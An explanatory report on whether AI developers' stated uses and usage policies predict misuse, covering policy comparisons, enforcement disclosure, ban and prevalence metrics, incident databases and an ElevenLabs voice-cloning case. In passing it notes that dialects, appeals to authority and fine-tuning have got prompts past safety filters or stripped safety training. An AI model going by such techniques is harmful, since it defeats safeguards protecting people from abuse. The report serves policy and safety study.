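# Do developers' stated uses predict how AI tools are misused?

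## Stated uses, usage rules and how misuse is measured

Companies that build AI tools state what the tools are for in advertisements, technical documentation or contracts, and most large developers also list uses they forbid. Some people still use the tools to harm or deceive others, for instance by cloning a stranger's voice or drafting a fraudulent email. Such use is misuse even if it breaks none of the developer's rules. The practical questions are whether the published statements give useful warning of later misuse, and whether any measurements show that developers' rules, barriers and blocks reduce it.

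*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) quotes the documentation of Grok-1, a language model that xAI released for anyone to download. xAI listed its purposes as question answering, information retrieval, creative writing and help with coding. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes what abusers tried to do with Claude, another general-purpose language model, between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, and biological misuse. None of these is among xAI's stated purposes, but asking for malware is asking for help with coding, and asking for a fake news story is asking for creative writing. Whether a list like xAI's predicts such abuse therefore depends on what "predict" means.

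### Where developers state a purpose

Marketing is the least precise source of stated uses. Product pages, launch posts and advertisements usually show an intended customer doing something useful, and they often reveal more than the technical documents about whom the developer hopes to serve.

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model, listing intended uses, uses the model is not meant for, and known limits. Developers differ in what they treat as a "use". In the examples Klyman collected, Microsoft described Phi-2 as best suited to prompts in question-and-answer, chat and code formats, which describes the input more than a purpose. The research group EleutherAI wrote that GPT-NeoX 20B was mainly for research and unfit for deployment as it stood. Meta warned against using its music generator, MusicGen, to create music that people would foreseeably find disturbing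 or offensive. Mistral's card for Mixtral-8x7B gave no intended use. Model cards are not enforceable and licences rarely refer to them, so a user who ignores one breaks no contract.

An acceptable-use policy sets out, in binding contract terms, what users may not do with a tool. It may be a separate document or part of the terms of service or the model's licence. It gives the developer grounds to limit a user's queries or close an account. Developers also use their policies to decide which training data to filter out or which requests to train the model to refuse.

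The documents do not always refer to each other. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, compares the rules for five widely used model families. (An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, outside the developer's control.) Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards do not mention it, and the models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which restricts no uses. Someone could therefore read everything that comes with a Qwen download and not learn that the policy exists.

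### What the policies forbid

Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, made the most detailed comparison of these policies. It covers 30 developers as of April 2024, 12 of which released the weights of their main model. Klyman read each policy line by line to list every distinct forbidden use, then counted a developer as having a category only where its wording was nearly identical to the category's. The final list had 127 categories.

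The policies most often named misinformation or disinformation and harassment or abuse, each in 26 of the 30. Privacy violations, discrimination and child sexual abuse material each appeared in 21. Far fewer policies named political content such as campaigning (9), medical advice (8), weapons (7), surveillance (7), plagiarism (4) or content that promotes eating disorders (4). All 30 prohibited illegal content, so the nine that did not name child sexual abuse material still prohibited it. But pro-anorexia material is generally legal, and a user could produce it on most of these services without breaking any specific rule.

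The lists of forbidden uses differ greatly in length. Anthropic named 69 uses, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, Perplexity 12, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi 6. Developers of open-weight models averaged 24.5 and the others 20, even though a developer that releases its model's files can seldom see what people do with them. Klyman suggests that this may be part of the reason, because a rule that a company cannot enforce against individuals places little burden on the company. Many open developers also copy a standard licence that contains a long list, and the sample excluded those with no policy.

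Two features of the lists limit their use as forecasts of misuse. First, some restrictions protect only the developer. Six developers barred users from training other models on their model's output, and another 16 barred them from building a competing service. Breaking such a rule is a violation, but it isn't misuse in the sense of harming or deceiving others. Second, how often a prohibition appears seems to depend more on the developer's exposure to risk than on the expected amount of harm. More policies name misinformation than child sexual abuse material, which Klyman interprets as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk.

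Later comparisons show much the same pattern, with a shared core of prohibitions and differences beyond it. The 2026 position paper found that the rules for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion all cover harm or infringement, breaking the law, and deceit, and differ mainly in what they add. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) examined five companies and found that all of them forbid inciting violence and abusing platforms. Only Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google had specific terms on sexually explicit content, and only xAI did not name bullying, humiliating or shaming people.

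The lists also change. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a line that forbade "military and warfare" uses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have also gradually reversed earlier bans on military applications and are seeking defence partnerships. Because an act that violates a policy one year can be allowed the next, a fair comparison has to use the policy in force on the day of the act.

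### How little developers disclose about enforcement

Developers disclose far less about what happens when someone breaks the rules. Of 14 developers that supplied transparency reports to researchers in 2024, ten described enforcement in general terms, eight stated whether users could appeal, and seven stated whether they explained their decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman concluded that nobody outside the companies could tell whether the policies were limiting dangerous uses, and suggested that some firms might publish them as public relations.

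*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of public disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that drop reflects stricter indicators and a different set of companies, but scores also fell for seven of the nine companies included in both years. The project's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

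Five of the 100 indicators concern acceptable-use policies. All 13 companies earned the two points for stating who may use the model and for what. The other three points cover the enforcement process, statistics on how often enforcement happens, and differences between regions. Only Anthropic earned all three. Meta earned none of them, and OpenAI, xAI, Midjourney, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba earned one each. OpenAI also disclosed less than it had in 2024, when it described a mix of human reviewers, automated classifiers, warnings, suspensions and bans. For its o3 model in 2025, Wan and colleagues found little more than a remark that the model can decline to call the image generator when a prompt may violate policy.

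The most recent review of how much misuse occurs is the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies. It draws on more than 150 documents about 13 organisations. It finds that providers report child sexual abuse material, but that the prevalence of other misuse "remains unknown". It also says that providers who host their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. If that is right, the data are missing more because companies choose not to collect or publish them than because they can't.

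### Three meanings of "predict"

Suppose a company advertises a voice-cloning service to authors who want to narrate their own audiobooks. A fraudster uses a social media clip to clone a young man's voice, then calls the man's grandmother to ask for bail money. Whether the company's statements predicted this depends on which of three tests is used.

The task test is whether the stated use names the task that the abuser performs. In this case it does, because the advertised product makes speech in a particular person's voice from a recording, which is what the fraudster needed. The test is informative for a narrow tool but almost uninformative for a general one, because almost anything a person might type into a chatbot falls under "question answering" or "creative writing".

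A stated use passes the purpose test if it names what the abuser wants or whom the abuser targets. The stated use in the example fails on both counts, because the company described narration by a consenting author and the abuser stole from a grandmother. Most stated uses should fail, since few companies advertise their products for fraud. The exceptions are worth looking for because a product advertised for a harmful purpose calls for a different response from one that abusers have repurposed.

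The rule test checks whether the list of forbidden uses covered the misuse in advance. A company passes if its terms barred impersonation or fraud before the phone call. A policy should get credit only where it names the kind of misuse, much as Klyman's coding required, because a clause against "illegal use" covers all crime and would let every policy pass. The rule must also predate the incident, since a rule written afterward didn't anticipate it. Klyman notes that ElevenLabs, the one audio developer in the sample, forbade tricking people into revealing account information such as passwords, possibly in response to concern about voice-cloning scams that already existed.

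Even a perfect result on the rule test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a list of 69 forbidden uses amounts to 69 predictions and the test doesn't penalize those that never come true. The list also doesn't rank abuses by how common or severe they will be, which a safety team with a limited budget would want to know.

### The controls

Developers have five main ways to address misuse. They work at different times, so the evidence that one succeeds differs from the evidence that another does.

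| Control | What the developer does | What would show a reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | Forbids a use in the contract and takes no further step | A lower misuse rate after the rule takes effect |
| Onboarding friction | Makes starting slower or costlier, through payment, a consent recording or manual approval | Less misuse among people who meet the barrier than among similar people who do not |
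| Know-your-customer (KYC) check | Verifies who the customer is, usually with an identity document, before or during access | Less misuse after the check, including misuse by people with borrowed or forged documents |
| Technical block | Makes the tool refuse, filter or lack a capability | Fewer successful attempts by real abusers, including those who rephrase |
| Ban | Closes an account after detecting a violation | Less misuse afterwards, including from new accounts that the same people open |

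There is a good case for relying on rules alone, because most users have no interest in forbidden content and companies with legal departments tend to obey contracts. Klyman thinks policies can restrain corporate users because of this tendency to obey contracts, but doubts that they change what the average individual does. Rules are often the only control left once an open-weight model is released. Their legal footing is also uncertain, because the licences rely on copyright and it is unclear whether copyright covers a trained model.

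Technical blocks act on everyone who uses a hosted service, whatever their motives. They are also the easiest control to overrate, because a developer can run a fixed set of harmful prompts and report the share refused, while abusers reword prompts that are refused. Klyman cites experiments in which uncommon dialects or appeals to authority got prompts past the filters, and others in which researchers removed a model's safety training by training it further through the developer's own interface. Only three of the 13 companies in the 2025 index (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) disclosed any evaluation of how well their safeguards work, and none published enough detail for an outsider to repeat it.

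Controls also restrict legitimate users. A ban on sexual content stops sex workers from making consensual images of themselves, and a ban on drug-related content can hamper services that try to reduce the harm of drug use. If a control halves misuse by turning away half of all users, it has achieved little, and the misuse rate (the share of all uses, outputs or accounts that are misuse) stays the same.

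Companies seldom change one control at a time. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are adopting "defence-in-depth", layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. This is probably sensible engineering, but it makes the effect of each safeguard difficult to measure. If a company adds a filter and an identity check in the same month and misuse falls, researchers can't tell from the fall alone how much each contributed.

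### Why bans are a poor measure of misuse

The number developers publish most readily is the number of accounts they have banned. For bans that are correct, a simple identity holds:

accounts banned = accounts × share misusing × share of those detected

Each term on the right can change independently, so the number on the left can rise for good or bad reasons. The figures below are invented.

| Half-year | Accounts | Share misusing | Misusing accounts | Share detected | Accounts banned |
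|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 2% | 200,000 | 10% | 20,000 |
| Less misuse, better detection | 10 million | 1% | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 |
| The same, after rapid growth | 30 million | 1% | 300,000 | 50% | 150,000 |
| More misuse, worse detection | 10 million | 3% | 300,000 | 5% | 15,000 |

Between the starting point and the next row, misuse halves while bans rise by a factor of two and a half. In the last row, misuse has grown by half and bans have fallen by a quarter, and a careless reader might mistake the drop in bans for progress. In the growth row, the misuse rate is half what it was at the start, but there are 100,000 more abusers.

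An outsider needs to know the number of accounts and the share of abusers detected to estimate the misuse rate from bans. Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. The share detected is even harder to find, because a company cannot work out how many abusers it missed from the number it caught. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year, but outsiders cannot tell from this increase alone whether misuse of Claude rose or fell.

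Published ban totals also include mistaken bans. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of content a platform acted on that violated its policies. At 80% precision, 50,000 correct bans appear in the published total as 62,500. Companies also ban accounts for reasons unrelated to harm, such as signing up from an unsupported country. In addition, one abuser who returns five times after an initial ban, and is banned each time, accounts for six bans.

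Other public records have the same weakness. Threat reports, in which a company describes selected abusers it found and banned, detail the abusers' methods but give no total from which to calculate a rate of misuse. Incident databases compile reported AI harms mostly from news stories, so they mostly cover harms that reporters noticed.

### Measuring the rate directly

Social media companies faced this problem earlier. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) explains the limits of the company's "proactive rate", the share of removed hate speech that Meta found before any user reported it. The rate had passed 97%, but it excluded hate speech that had not been removed. Meta therefore described its most important metric as prevalence, the estimated percentage of all content views that were of violating content.

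*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) writes this out for a single day. Each item *j* has a number of views *C*, and a label *Y* that equals 1 if the item violates the policy in force that day and 0 if it does not:

prevalence = Σ (*C*ⱼ × *Y*ⱼ) / Σ *C*ⱼ

If a thousand violating images get ten views each on a day with 10 million views in total, prevalence is 0.1%. If one of those images then gets another 90,000 views, prevalence rises to about 1%, though the number of violating images has not changed. The platform can't label everything, so it labels a sample and estimates the rest. When a language model does the labelling, its judgements can drift, so staff have to keep checking them against human judgements.

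A change in prevalence is much better evidence than a change in removals, because the sample includes content that the platform's detection missed. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits this fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points, which Meta attributes to world events. Outside events can also push a rate down, so better enforcement may not fully explain the fall in adult nudity and sexual activity.

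The method would need some changes for AI tools. Posts get many views, whereas much AI output reaches only one person or a few. A non-consensual sexual image (a sexualised AI image of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent) can do great damage in a single school while adding almost nothing to total views. For a chatbot or an image generator, the share of sampled conversations or outputs that are misuse is probably the better rate. Severity needs to be assessed separately, whichever rate is used.

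### Displacement

A company can measure misuse of its own service perfectly and still overstate what a control achieved, because some abusers go elsewhere. For example, if an identity check cut misuse of a hypothetical service from 5,000 cases a month to 1,000, the company could truthfully announce an 80% reduction. But if 3,000 of the 4,000 missing cases had moved to a rival site that requires no identification, total misuse across the two services would have fallen only to 4,000, a 20% reduction.

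In general, the true reduction is the fall on the service multiplied by the share that does not move elsewhere, which here is 4,000 × (1 − 0.75) = 1,000. The full 80% reduction holds only if nobody moves, and if everyone does, the check lowers one company's figures but changes nothing for victims. Evidence about the restricted service alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

One remedy is to compare the service with a similar one that introduced no check, which would also show whether misuse was falling everywhere anyway. But if the check displaced abusers to the second service, misuse there rises, and the gap between the two services exaggerates the benefit. A better design tracks total misuse across all the places abusers might plausibly go. Open-weight models are the hardest of these to include, because a person who runs a model at home has no account to ban and leaves no usage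 record with the developer.

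## What records of misuse incidents show

Companies publish so little about how often people misuse their tools that outsiders depend mostly on collections of news stories. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), one of the more detailed early analyses, was written by researchers at Google and examined media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. Its results are best read as a history of what journalists noticed in the first year or so of widespread public use, because people now have far more capable tools.

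### How the researchers coded 191 cases

The team collected reports with a proprietary "social listening" tool that drew on millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They also searched news and blogs by hand, combining terms such as "deepfake" or "Midjourney" with terms such as "fake" or "victim". After they removed duplicates and irrelevant items, 191 cases remained.

Two authors read each report separately, noted the tactics involved, and discussed disagreements until they agreed. Where a report gave enough detail, they also recorded who was responsible, whom or what that person targeted, and why. They call their reading of people's motives an educated guess.

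Marchal and colleagues counted deliberate uses of AI that may cause harm and attacks on AI systems themselves. They included demonstrations by security researchers but excluded accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a fact.

Ten of the tactics exploit what a tool normally does. Impersonation means acting as a real person, as when robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire. Appropriated likeness means altering a real person's image or other features without acting as that person; in one case, someone edited photographs of detained Indian wrestlers to make them smile. Sockpuppeting means inventing people, and falsification means fabricating events, places or documents. Scaling and amplification covers mass production and automated distribution. Nine other tactics attack the AI system, for example by giving it instructions that override its own.

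One case can involve several tactics, so the researchers' tally of tactics by goal comes to 249 pairings. The shares below are calculated from that tally.

| Tactic | Pairings | Share | Most common goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 55 | 22% | Scams and fraud (22) |
| Scaling and amplification | 34 | 14% | Profit (14) |
| Sockpuppeting | 31 | 12% | Influencing opinion (12) |
| Falsification | 29 | 12% | Influencing opinion (14) |
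| Non-consensual sexual images of adults | 22 | 9% | Profit (11) |
| Appropriated likeness | 20 | 8% | Influencing opinion (12) |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 11 | 4% | Profit (4) |
| Child sexual abuse material | 9 | 4% | Harassment (4) |
| Targeting and personalisation | 5 | 2% | Influencing opinion, scams (2 each) |
| Counterfeiting | 3 | 1% | Scams and fraud (2) |
| Attacks on AI systems (nine tactics) | 30 | 12% | Research (28) |

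Influencing public opinion was the most common goal, with 66 pairings (27%). Making money from products or services followed with 51 (20%), then scams and fraud with 45 (18%), research with 37 (15%) and harassment with 16 (6%). The paper calls these percentages shares of reported cases, but a case with three tactics counts three times. The total also includes research demonstrations. Without them, influencing opinion accounts for 31% of pairings, profit for 24% and scams for 21%.

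The goals cover very different acts. Much of the political material was emotive images about war, unrest or economic decline, or "leaked" recordings of politicians. The profit category includes people who flooded Amazon with machine-written books and people who sold sexual videos of celebrities. In the costliest fraud described in the paper, scammers imitated several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and obtained $25 million. Harassment mostly involved sexual images of women and girls, but it also included cloned voices, such as the celebrity clips that users of the forum 4chan made in early 2023.

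### Ordinary features and unbroken rules

Nearly nine in ten of the recorded tactics used a tool's normal capabilities. Of the 30 pairings that involved an attack on an AI system, 28 were research. The other two involved a tool that lets artists corrupt the training data of models that copy their work, and a chatbot without content restrictions. Marchal and colleagues conclude that most reported misuse required minimal technical expertise. People ran impersonation scams and forged documents long before generative AI, which made both cheaper and let more people do them.

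A later study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), coded 499 incidents from two public databases and found a similar pattern. It classed 198 incidents as malicious use, but found only 19 in which a system misbehaved because someone had crafted prompts to defeat it, and 13 in which a safety feature failed.

Both results probably understate technical skill. A journalist who receives a fake video can describe it, but usually doesn't know whether its maker typed one sentence or spent a week getting past a filter. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that people may bypass safeguards without publicity, and that the press seldom covers hidden uses such as disguising malicious code. Only 3 of their 249 pairings had a cyberattack as the goal. The evidence better supports a narrower finding, that much of the visible harm required nothing beyond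 what an ordinary user could do.

Some of the recorded misuse also broke no rule. A Philadelphia sheriff's campaign website carried favourable news stories that consultants had fabricated with AI. Other campaigns cloned candidates' voices to address voters in languages the candidates did not speak, or used software that held tailored phone conversations. Two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to lobby Congress about guns. Marchal and colleagues write that such uses are often not overtly malicious and do not explicitly violate a tool's terms, but that undisclosed use can mislead people and erode trust. They also object to using the likeness of the dead, who cannot consent.

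The gap in the rules is consistent with Klyman's finding that few policies name political campaigning. Developers generally prohibit sexual images, however, whatever the user's purpose. A company that counts only violations of its policy would therefore record most of the sexual abuse it detects but miss much of the undisclosed campaigning. It is debatable whether all of that campaigning is misuse, since a candidate who translates a speech and labels the voice as synthetic deceives nobody.

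### Advertised uses beside recorded misuse

The researchers also counted which kinds of output each tactic involved and found 258 links, of which 86 were to images, 78 to text, 51 to audio and 43 to video. The second column below lists typical selling points of each kind of tool, since most of the news reports can't be compared with one product's own advertising.

| Output | Typical advertised uses | Most frequent tactics in the 2024 study | Where they match |
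|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Narration, dubbing, voice-overs | Impersonation (28 of 51) | Same task, different purpose |
| Video | Advertisements, training films, digital presenters | Impersonation (21 of 43), sexual images of adults (11) | Same task for impersonation, different purpose |
| Image | Illustration, photo editing, product pictures | Sockpuppeting (17 of 86), falsification (16), scaling (15), appropriated likeness (12), sexual images of adults (11) | Same task for most, different purpose |
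| Text | Drafting, marketing copy, customer service | Scaling (24 of 78), sockpuppeting (18), falsification (12) | Same task, and sometimes nearly the same purpose |

Stated uses match recorded misuse most clearly for audio tools, where impersonation made up more than half of the audio links. Video was almost as concentrated, with impersonation and sexual images making up three quarters of its links. An image generator's advertised tasks predict misuse less well, because the recorded abuses range from profile pictures for invented people to fake photographs of an explosion at the Pentagon. For text generators, as for any general tool, advertised tasks are close to useless for predicting misuse.

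As expected, a developer's stated purpose usually doesn't predict misuse, but it does in two groups of cases. The first is services that charge to "undress" photographs of real people, where the advertised purpose is the abuse. The second is companies that offer to produce marketing articles in bulk or to telephone voters, which is close to what content farms and some political campaigns did with such tools. This second group is also the least likely to break a rule, because the harm often lies in the volume or the lack of disclosure, and a list of forbidden topics covers neither.

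Marchal and colleagues note that many common abuses depend on capabilities that developers are working to improve, such as photorealism. Developers' product plans may therefore be more useful than their usage rules for predicting which abuses will become easier.

Only one category in these studies directly concerns foresight. Li and colleagues used the code "unanticipated use" when a developer had failed to foresee a plausible use of the system, and they applied it to 6 of their 499 incidents. This low figure is weak evidence about foresight because the coders worked from public summaries, which rarely reveal what a developer expected.

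### The databases in 2025 and 2026

Three public databases now hold most of the collected reports, and a fourth project classifies the contents of one of them.

| Collection | How entries get in | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | People submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors review them | Entry numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026 |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software groups news articles, and language models sort them | About 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026 |
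| AIAAIC Repository | People submit incidents and controversies, and editors review them | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Language models classify entries from the AIID | No separate incidents |

The first count comes from the AI Incident Database's front page, the second from the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the third from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). The totals differ because each collection has different criteria for inclusion. The OECD's monitor includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues examined the monitor in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), hazards made up 5,312 of its 14,530 entries.

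All of the collections that publish running totals are growing quickly. The OECD listed about 14,652 entries in early May 2026, a third more than seven months earlier. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AIID, counted 108 new entries between November 2025 and January 2026, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 more between May and July.

Deception and fraud are the most common kinds of misuse in recent incident records. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35% of all incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. Within that group, 329 of 426 incidents fall under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". Another page from the repository attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. The news site TechRound reports that Cybernews, a technology publication, classed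 179 of the AIID's 346 entries for 2025 as deepfakes.

The difference from the 2023–24 study may reflect a shift from politics to fraud, but it may also arise because the projects used different categories and the AIID also covers accidents and biased decisions. Yearly AIID totals also vary by source. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives 362 incidents for 2025, while Cybernews counted 346, probably because editors keep adding older events.

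The 148 entries from May to July 2026 show how much an editor's choices affect the record. Atherton sorted 27 of them under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, 19 under errors in legal and other formal records, and 12 under synthetic sexual imagery. Of the 25 political entries, 14 concern Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election there and then searched back through the local press. The search preserved incidents that international media had ignored, but ranking countries by these entries would put Kosovo, which has under two million people, first for political deepfakes. Atherton warns against reading the groups as measures of frequency.

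### How often anyone names the tool

Comparing a misuse with a stated use requires knowing which tool the abuser used. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Booth quotes Atherton's explanation that a scam on Facebook or Instagram implicates Meta, but nobody reports which tool made the fake.

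Incident titles identify the AI tool less often for fraud than for chatbot harms. Of the first 25 of the 27 scam entries in Atherton's summer list, none has a voice, image or video generator named in its title, although two titles include platforms that scam networks reportedly used. By contrast, 9 of the first 10 entries about chatbots and self-harm or violence have ChatGPT, its underlying model or Character.AI in the title. Unlike a chat log, a cloned voice on the telephone doesn't show which product made it. The full entries may hold more detail than their titles.

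Rankings of companies by number of incidents are misleading. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and corporate disclosures, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI has many users and a famous product, so it would rank high even if its misuse rate were ordinary. The maker of an obscure voice cloner could have a very high rate and never appear in the records.

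Incident reports describe what went wrong, but they rarely state what the system was for, even when the tool is known. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a workaround by Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software. Trustible's system uses AI to write, for each incident, a plausible statement of purpose that someone could have written before the tool's release, then compares that statement with a client's planned use. This may help a company find relevant precedents, but it cannot test whether developers' statements predict misuse, because the system reconstructs the statement of purpose after the incident.

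### Why the counts give no misuse rate

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages an incident must pass through before it becomes a database entry: someone detects the harm, attributes it to AI, records it and discloses it, and then the database captures the report and judges it to be within scope. The losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of celebrity deepfakes pass each stage but only 50% of private frauds do. About 26% of the deepfakes (0.8⁶) and under 2% of the frauds (0.5⁶) would reach the database. If the two abuses were equally common, the database would contain about 17 times as many celebrity deepfakes as private frauds.

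The records fairly clearly overrepresent newsworthy events and English-language reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, and that contributors submit only a small fraction of what journalists publish, almost all of it in English. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produce a single event to report.

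Famous victims also distort the records, because journalists recognise a fake of a celebrity, readers care about it, and follow-up stories appear for weeks. The AIID's editors try to combine such stories into one entry, but the OECD's software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of the same event can become a separate entry. The OECD's monitor also includes general stories. *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), for example, is a single entry about criminals in many countries.

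Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect of this duplication for one kind of harm. They searched the OECD's monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. Such cases are failures of the system more than misuse by a user, but the same software collects both. The search produced 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, a change too small to interpret.

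Incident counts also don't reflect the number of victims, because each entry counts as one however many people were harmed. One recent entry in the AI Incident Database covers a Taiwanese romance scam in which prosecutors say a gang used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Another covers a single altered video of a Slovenian surgeon promoting a bogus parasite remedy.

Even a complete list of harms would lack a denominator, the number of uses or users needed to calculate a rate. Rates can be calculated for self-driving cars because US operators must report certain crashes and the industry publishes estimates of miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues calculate that reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but mileage grew from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

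No comparable figures exist for most misuse. The same researchers applied their method to deepfake scams and to AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, but could not establish whether either was becoming more or less frequent relative to exposure. For the cyberattacks, the AIID had one matching entry in the first year and two in the second. Verizon counted 927 and then 1,300 confirmed data breaches at financial firms of all sizes in an industry report, but did not record how many involved AI. The researchers could classify voice-clone fraud only by dividing the number of cases by a broad population that fraudsters might target. The useful figure would be the number of people fraudsters actually called, but attackers do not declare their attempts and hardly anyone reports the calls that fail.

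Comparing incident counts from year to year is useful only if reporting habits stay the same, and they probably have not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that public interest in AI rises with its use and brings in more reports, but that journalists may lose interest in individual incidents as the technology becomes routine. The paper suggests that underreporting is the larger effect, but it has no direct measurement. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as the number of entries has risen. Because that share is calculated from news articles, it measures what journalists write about rather than what users do.

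Classifying incidents also introduces error. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts and eight language models each classified ten incidents. The experts' agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the team refined its instructions using the same ten incidents, the best model matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five classification schemes, but this result still needs testing on other incidents.

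These records are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists and of how people carry it out. They can also give a rough minimum count of cases once duplicates are removed. For harms that are already widespread, including non-consensual sexual images, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the tools and platforms.

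## Commercial voice cloning: ElevenLabs and its competitors

Reports of fraud with cloned voices seldom identify the product used. ElevenLabs is the best-documented exception, because journalists and investigators linked it to two well-known abuses. The first occurred within a week of the product's launch in January 2023, when anyone could clone a voice for free, and the second a year later, when cloning required a credit card. The two cases offer a rough test of whether requiring a credit card prevents misuse, although nobody published a count of misuse before or after the requirement.

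### How cloning works

A text-to-speech model learns from recordings of many speakers how written words sound and how voices differ in pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm. To clone someone's voice, the service typically converts a sample of their speech into a set of numbers describing these features, which the model uses to read any typed text in a similar voice. The sample can be short because the model has already been trained to produce speech, so the sample only has to supply the features of the new voice. In January 2023, Vice reported that ElevenLabs asked for a clean recording of more than a minute. By 2025, according to NBC Miami, many services could imitate someone well from a few seconds of audio.

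Voice cloning software can copy a voice without the speaker's consent. A clip taken from a stranger's video works as well as a narrator's own recording, so a developer that wants to require consent has to add a separate check.

### The launch and the 4chan clips

ElevenLabs released a test version of its software on 23 January 2023. The company promised in its press release to "revolutionize audio storytelling", as Harrison Dupré reports in *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*, and named newsletters, books and videos as target uses on its website. It also marketed the software for dubbing films, television and YouTube videos, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023).

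The company also promoted a use closer to the later misuse. Gizmodo's *AI Voice Simulator Easily Abused to Deepfake Celebrities Spouting Racism and Homophobia* notes that the company spent launch week saying its system could reproduce the voices of Polish television personalities. Imitating famous people was therefore a selling point, so the stated uses clearly pass the task test. They fail the purpose test because the company was addressing publishers and film-makers.

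On 29 January, six days after the launch, users of the forum 4chan posted clips of cloned celebrity voices. In one, a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*, and in another, a voice like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about a member of Congress. Other clips were jokes or erotica. The Verge's reporters tried the service and found a "complete lack of safeguards". They cloned President Biden's voice and made it announce an invasion of Russia.

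At first, little evidence tied the 4chan clips to ElevenLabs. Vice had found one post that contained both a wide selection of clips and a link to the company's test version. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* quotes ElevenLabs as saying that the malicious content came from "free anonymous accounts", a statement that largely settled the matter. The company also said it was banning accounts whose harmful content broke its policies, so it evidently thought an existing rule covered the clips.

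The day after the clips appeared, ElevenLabs said it might guard against misuse by asking for payment details, requiring full identification, or having staff check every cloning request by hand. On 31 January it limited voice cloning to paid accounts, though free accounts could still use the ready-made voices. The company also promised a tool that would let anyone check whether a clip came from its software.

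Harrison Dupré thought that manual checks would have been the safest but least profitable option. ElevenLabs also considered having users read a set text aloud, so that the voice in the sample would have to match the person at the microphone. Its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, told TechTarget that this traditional method was hard to rely on because the reading could be computer-generated, and that the problem might get worse.

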